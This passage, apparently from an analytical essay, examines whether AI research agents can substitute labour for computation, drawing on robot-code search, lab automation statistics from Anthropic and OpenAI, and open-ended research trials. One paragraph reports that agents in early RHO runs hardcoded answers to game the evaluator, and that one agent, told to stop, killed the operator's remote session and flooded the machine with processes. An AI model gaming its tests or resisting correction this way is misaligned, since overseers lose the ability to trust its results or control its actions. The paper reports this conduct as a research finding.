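Here the explicit program handled change better than the networks. It can measure where an object is and calculate a path to it, while a network that has memorised typical positions may reach for the wrong place. This is evidence against the assumption that tailored rules are always more brittle than networks.

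But people had given RHO ready-made functions for perception, grasping and movement, whereas the networks had to learn the whole chain from images to movements. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that the success of coding agents on robots depends on how abstract the available commands are, so whoever designed those functions deserves some of the credit. RHO has also run only in simulation, and the changed tasks still involve picking up objects and putting them down. The branches and routines in such programs may fit the original task too closely to help with a very different one, a risk that *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) raises about robot code in general.

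On Robosuite, another set of simulated tasks, RHO's 200 rounds of revision cost $2,821 in model use and produced a program that succeeded in 70% of trials. A single session with the same model cost $3.19 and produced one that succeeded in 30%. The paper doesn't compare these costs with the computation used to train π0.5 or OpenVLA, so a laboratory can't use it to judge which approach gives more for the same money. It does show that more search made the tailored program much better. The average covers very different results on individual tasks, from 100 successes in 100 trials at wiping up a spill to one in 100 at fitting a nut.

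RHO's designers wanted to avoid the problem Javed described, in which a new approach is abandoned because it looks worse at first. Their search keeps any version that is the best at some individual task, even if its average is poor. In the Robosuite run, only a few branches were productive, and the final program came from one of them. Elmaaroufi and colleagues believe that a search following a single branch would have missed it, though they did not test such a search with the same budget.

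### Why small tests favour small gains

Each of these agents had an evaluator that could score a candidate in minutes. So did AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025 that searches for better algorithms. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaEvolve works in areas where a computer can check both whether a program is valid and how good it is. Karpathy expects weaker results in areas without such checks. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, according to The Decoder.

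Even with a clear score, testing ideas only at small scale can rule out the most valuable ones. Suppose a new kind of network is 10% less efficient than the current one in a five-minute run, but its relative efficiency grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in computation, which is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer relative to the LSTM. At a thousand times the computation, it would be 0.9 × 2.4³ ≈ 12 times as efficient as the current network. Autoresearch would discard the new network after the first run but keep a learning rate that saves 1% of the computation.

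Karpathy has suggested having many agents tune small models and moving the most promising ideas up to larger ones. The larger tests would filter out ideas that work only at small scale, as they did in the search for Lion, but ideas that do poorly on the small models would not reach those tests.

A laboratory could instead test every idea at several sizes and see how its advantage changes. If the experiments take 5, 50 and 500 minutes, each idea takes 555 minutes, so the computation for 700 five-minute experiments would cover about six ideas. An agent that can propose thousands of changes a day would then gain little from its speed, and the laboratory would again have to rely on judgement to choose which six to try. Under these conditions, a shortage of computation for experiments, the constraint studied in the economic models, would push automated research towards small gains.

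He and colleagues argue more broadly that agents which only try to raise a final score overfit to the test and sample blindly. Their best evidence comes from an analysis of agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. These agents submit whichever solution did best in their own validation tests. If they had instead submitted the one that did best on the hidden test, they would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of the competitions. So the agents had often already found a better solution but did not submit it.

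Some agents go further and attack the evaluator. In early RHO runs, agents wrote fixed answers for particular trials. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues told one agent to stop, it ended the operator's remote session and overloaded the machine with new processes. The team then put the scoring code and test data out of the agents' reach because they no longer trusted instructions to prevent such behavior.

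The criticism that these agents sample blindly is too strong for some of the cases above. Codex watched recordings of its failures in Breakout and changed its approach when tuning stopped working on Ant. AutoTTS did worse without its logs because the agent had been using them to work out what had gone wrong. Some results also held outside the original test, since AutoTTS's rule carried over to another subject and Karpathy's changes to a larger model. A more accurate criticism is that most of what these agents found, such as a better setting, a new combination of stopping rules or a standard planning method, was close to what people already knew.

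He and colleagues propose keeping the final test separate and giving agents a second signal that rewards an experiment for ruling out an explanation or finding where a pattern stops holding. They compare this with fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program altered inputs. A fuzzer rarely hits a bug, so it records which parts of the program each input has reached and concentrates on unexplored ones. In their trial, which used a simulated physics world, an agent with such a signal discovered a hidden law, while agents that only optimised a score kept fitting the data they already had.

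Nobody yet knows what the equivalent signal would be for machine learning. A fuzzer can count the branches of a program, but no such count exists for possible learning methods. He and colleagues also limit their proposal to search within a stated research problem, so it would not help an agent decide to change the problem, for example from tuning a five-minute training run to finding out what makes a method improve with scale.

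## Evidence from AI laboratories and open-ended research trials

Most of the agents in the previous section worked on small problems that took minutes to test. Anthropic and OpenAI run agents on their own research, with far more computation, and both have published figures on how much of the work the agents do. If plentiful AI labour makes progress less dependent on computation, these laboratories should be among the first places where this effect appears.

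### What Anthropic counts

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's language model, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

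The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it did not save four years of work.

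In September 2026, Anthropic added a measure of who does the research, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company went through internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI:

- At level 0, AI plays no part.
- At level 3, AI "collaborates". It can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, AI "leads". It can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
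- At level 5, AI works with no human in the loop.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise came between March and August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level, and none was at level 5.

A share like this can jump without research getting much faster. If a new model is just good enough that engineers can stop closely directing it on a common type of task, all tasks of that type move from "collaborates" to "leads" at once, even if each takes nearly as long as before.

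Both measures show that Anthropic can now get much of its engineering done by computation, which is the situation Patel asked Sutton about. Neither shows whether the agents built general training methods or sets of rules for single products, so even if agents wrote 100% of the code, either answer to Patel's question could still be right.

### The 52-fold speed-up

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

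The 52 measures how many times faster the code runs, not how fast Claude works. If a laboratory could speed up its real training runs by the same factor, the gain would be worth as much as having 52 times the chips. That would equal about two and a half years of growth in computation at the fivefold yearly rate used in the timing argument, or about eight and a half years at one doubling every 18 months.

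But Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains large models. Karpathy's agent, which started from a program he had tuned by hand for months, saved 11%. The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52, because every model started from the same code.

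### Why research as a whole has sped up less

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues took their fourfold figure from this survey. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

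Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is lower still. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

These figures can all be roughly right. Suppose people spend 50 days of a 100-day project working and the other 50 waiting for training runs. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up one part or both.

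| | People's work | Training runs | Total | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 days | 50 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Work 4 times as fast | 12.5 days | 50 days | 62.5 days | 1.6 |
| Work 52 times as fast | 1 day | 50 days | 51 days | 1.96 |
| Work 4 times as fast, runs 1.5 times as fast | 12.5 days | 33.3 days | 45.8 days | 2.2 |

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, it makes the whole project 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. When s is one half, even infinitely fast work on that share only doubles the overall speed. If people's own work becomes four times as fast but the laboratory becomes less than twice as fast, more than a third of the original time must have gone to things that AI has not sped up.

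The even split between work and waiting is invented, but the pattern in the last two rows holds more widely. Once AI has made the work four times as fast, making the training runs 1.5 times as fast helps more than making the work another 13 times as fast. Agents that save computation, as in the training-code test, could therefore speed up research more than agents that only replace labour.

The calculation also leaves out that a researcher can start a second project while the first one trains. Waiting then matters less, but the second project needs chips too, so research is limited by how many experiments the laboratory can run at once instead of by time.

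Human review, as well as computation, could make up the slow half. Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A laboratory held up by review can fix the problem with better reviewers, human or AI, and doesn't necessarily need more chips for experiments.

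### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), such a system does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

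The intern still needs a lot of human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at researchers' requests, with tasks grouped by how long they would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition. The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, but they make agents' working hours a poor measure of how much human labour the agents replace.

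OpenAI also sorted the text that its coding agents write by type of research work. Between January and August 2026, the amount of text of every type increased, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning stayed a very small share of the text. That share probably understates the agents' influence on decisions a little, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

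The figure most relevant to the question of computation is the number of experiments per researcher who runs them. In August 2026 it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose alongside greater use of Codex, which suggests that AI labour lets people run more experiments. But OpenAI notes that its available computation also grew significantly over the same period, so the rise would be expected whether labour or chips had been the limit.

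### Where the computation goes

A laboratory has to divide its chips among experiments, the final training of new models, and the agents that do research. If a laboratory shifted chips from experiments to agents and progress continued at the same rate, that would be good evidence that research effort can replace computation for experiments. OpenAI's post doesn't report how the company divides its chips, but it shows that agents have become a substantial expense.

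By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at customer prices. The member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, whereas before June agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the chips that run these agents could have been used for experiments.

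Anthropic has disclosed a different division, which separates research by its purpose. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computation for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI systems drove themselves. The Business Times adds that Anthropic counted computation as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher. These numbers don't supply the figures for research computation that Whitfill and Wu lacked.

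An unplanned event at OpenAI gives a better clue to how scarce chips are. On August 7, 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most capable model at the time, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

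Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in that work and total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips almost immediately. If OpenAI had been short of ideas or of people to carry them out, many of the chips would have sat idle for at least a few days.

A company that has already paid for its chips will run low-value experiments on them rather than leave them idle, so full use of the chips shows that extra computation was worth something to researchers, but not that it was worth more than extra labour. The data are also limited to one week and one type of training.

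### What researchers name as the limit

OpenAI calls computation "another gating factor" for progress and expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The table above would lead us to expect this, since waiting for training runs takes up a larger share of a project as people's work gets faster.

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once. It also reports that working with capable models has produced far more ideas and projects than Anthropic can pursue. One employee said that people now have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before.

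If ideas are already in surplus, a million more AI researchers proposing ideas would add little, though good ideas may still be scarce. Favaro and Clark say people are still better at research taste, which includes choosing problems and recognising dead ends. A laboratory with better taste would need fewer experiments to find an improvement, so judgement can replace some computation. Neither company is entirely disinterested on this question, since both need to persuade investors to pay for chips.

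Favaro and Clark expect that AI can drive progress even without good taste, because new paradigms such as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. There is some doubt about how much this would achieve, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they calculated for language models to two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. However, most of that gain appeared only as laboratories scaled up, which took the kind of incremental work that Favaro and Clark describe.

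In the laboratories' most extreme scenario, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace of progress depends entirely on the available computation or on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. Only the second factor matters for Patel's question, and the laboratories' figures don't show how large its effect is.

### An open problem with a clear score

Anthropic has also tested whether agents can run a research project from start to finish. The agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In this setting, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, which are often wrong. A score of 0% means the strong model only matches its weak supervisor, and 100% means it performs as well as it would after training on correct answers.

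Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude-powered agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran tests and shared findings with each other, reached 97%. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computation, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

AI labour seems to have achieved a great deal here with little computation. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had found something that worked at the scale they were able to test, as can happen with autoresearch's five-minute runs. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

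Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

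Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, which made it easier for the models to suggest something better. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but not that they choose better next steps than people overall.

### Unpublished research questions

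Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

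An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for thinking and writing, and further credit for experiments on GPUs. It could start subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. An author of the original paper then reviewed the result as a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although the team had to fix one bug in the harness and ask for a more readable rewrite. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the paper on the detector scored 1, both clear rejections. In the detector paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such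 signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agent studying personality used just over a third of its $3,000, and the other used about 40%. The first had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Within fourteen hours, the second had rejected all six approaches it considered, after tests too small to justify doing so. It then spent the remaining days on a paper about its negative result.

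The agents clearly had enough computation to test their ideas on larger and more varied data, but they relied on small sets of examples that they had picked or made up themselves. Sutton complained that human researchers put in their own knowledge when they could have relied on computation, and these agents, which learned from human text, did something similar.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews as a training signal, which would give open-ended research something like the evaluator it lacks. They add that both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised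 a good one.

The team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing different hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale. It improved on the earlier work by using a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, but the experiments were again too small and the paper made no new contribution. A larger budget might have helped somewhat. In earlier trial runs, switching off Opus 4.8's reasoning had led to much worse papers.

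Two papers are a very small sample to generalise from. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and each had already answered the question in their own way. No human team worked under the same six-day limit for comparison, and the original authors had spent much longer and used far more GPU time. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had failed. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it has released the reviews so that others can check its reading of them.

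The trial also doesn't show how much of a laboratory's progress depends on this kind of research. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But those sessions include jobs such as finding out why a software upgrade was crashing thousands of training runs, where everyone can tell when the problem is solved. If most progress comes from work like that, agents could speed up progress a great deal while still failing at NeurIPS papers.

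### Research without experiments

Theoretical research needs few or no training runs, so agents can turn computation into results by reasoning alone. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas.

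Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has confirmed several results. It is unknown how much of the rest is correct or new. The scarce input here was people's time to check the output, rather than computation or ideas. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work.

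The largest project Gusev and Bernal Neira describe is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, the company announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof when the two wrote about it. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens. An outside estimate puts the price for a customer at between several million and about ten million dollars, and includes a guess that OpenAI's own cost was near one million.

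If the proof holds up, it supports Sutton's advice about where to spend money, because a general model produced it using a very large amount of computation. It also bears on Eth and Davidson's suggestion that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might turn to designing AI systems explicitly. In mathematics, agents can make progress by thought alone when a computer can check each step. But a proof assistant can't be used to determine how well a hand-written AI system will recognise speech or drive a car, so somebody would still have to run the system to find out.
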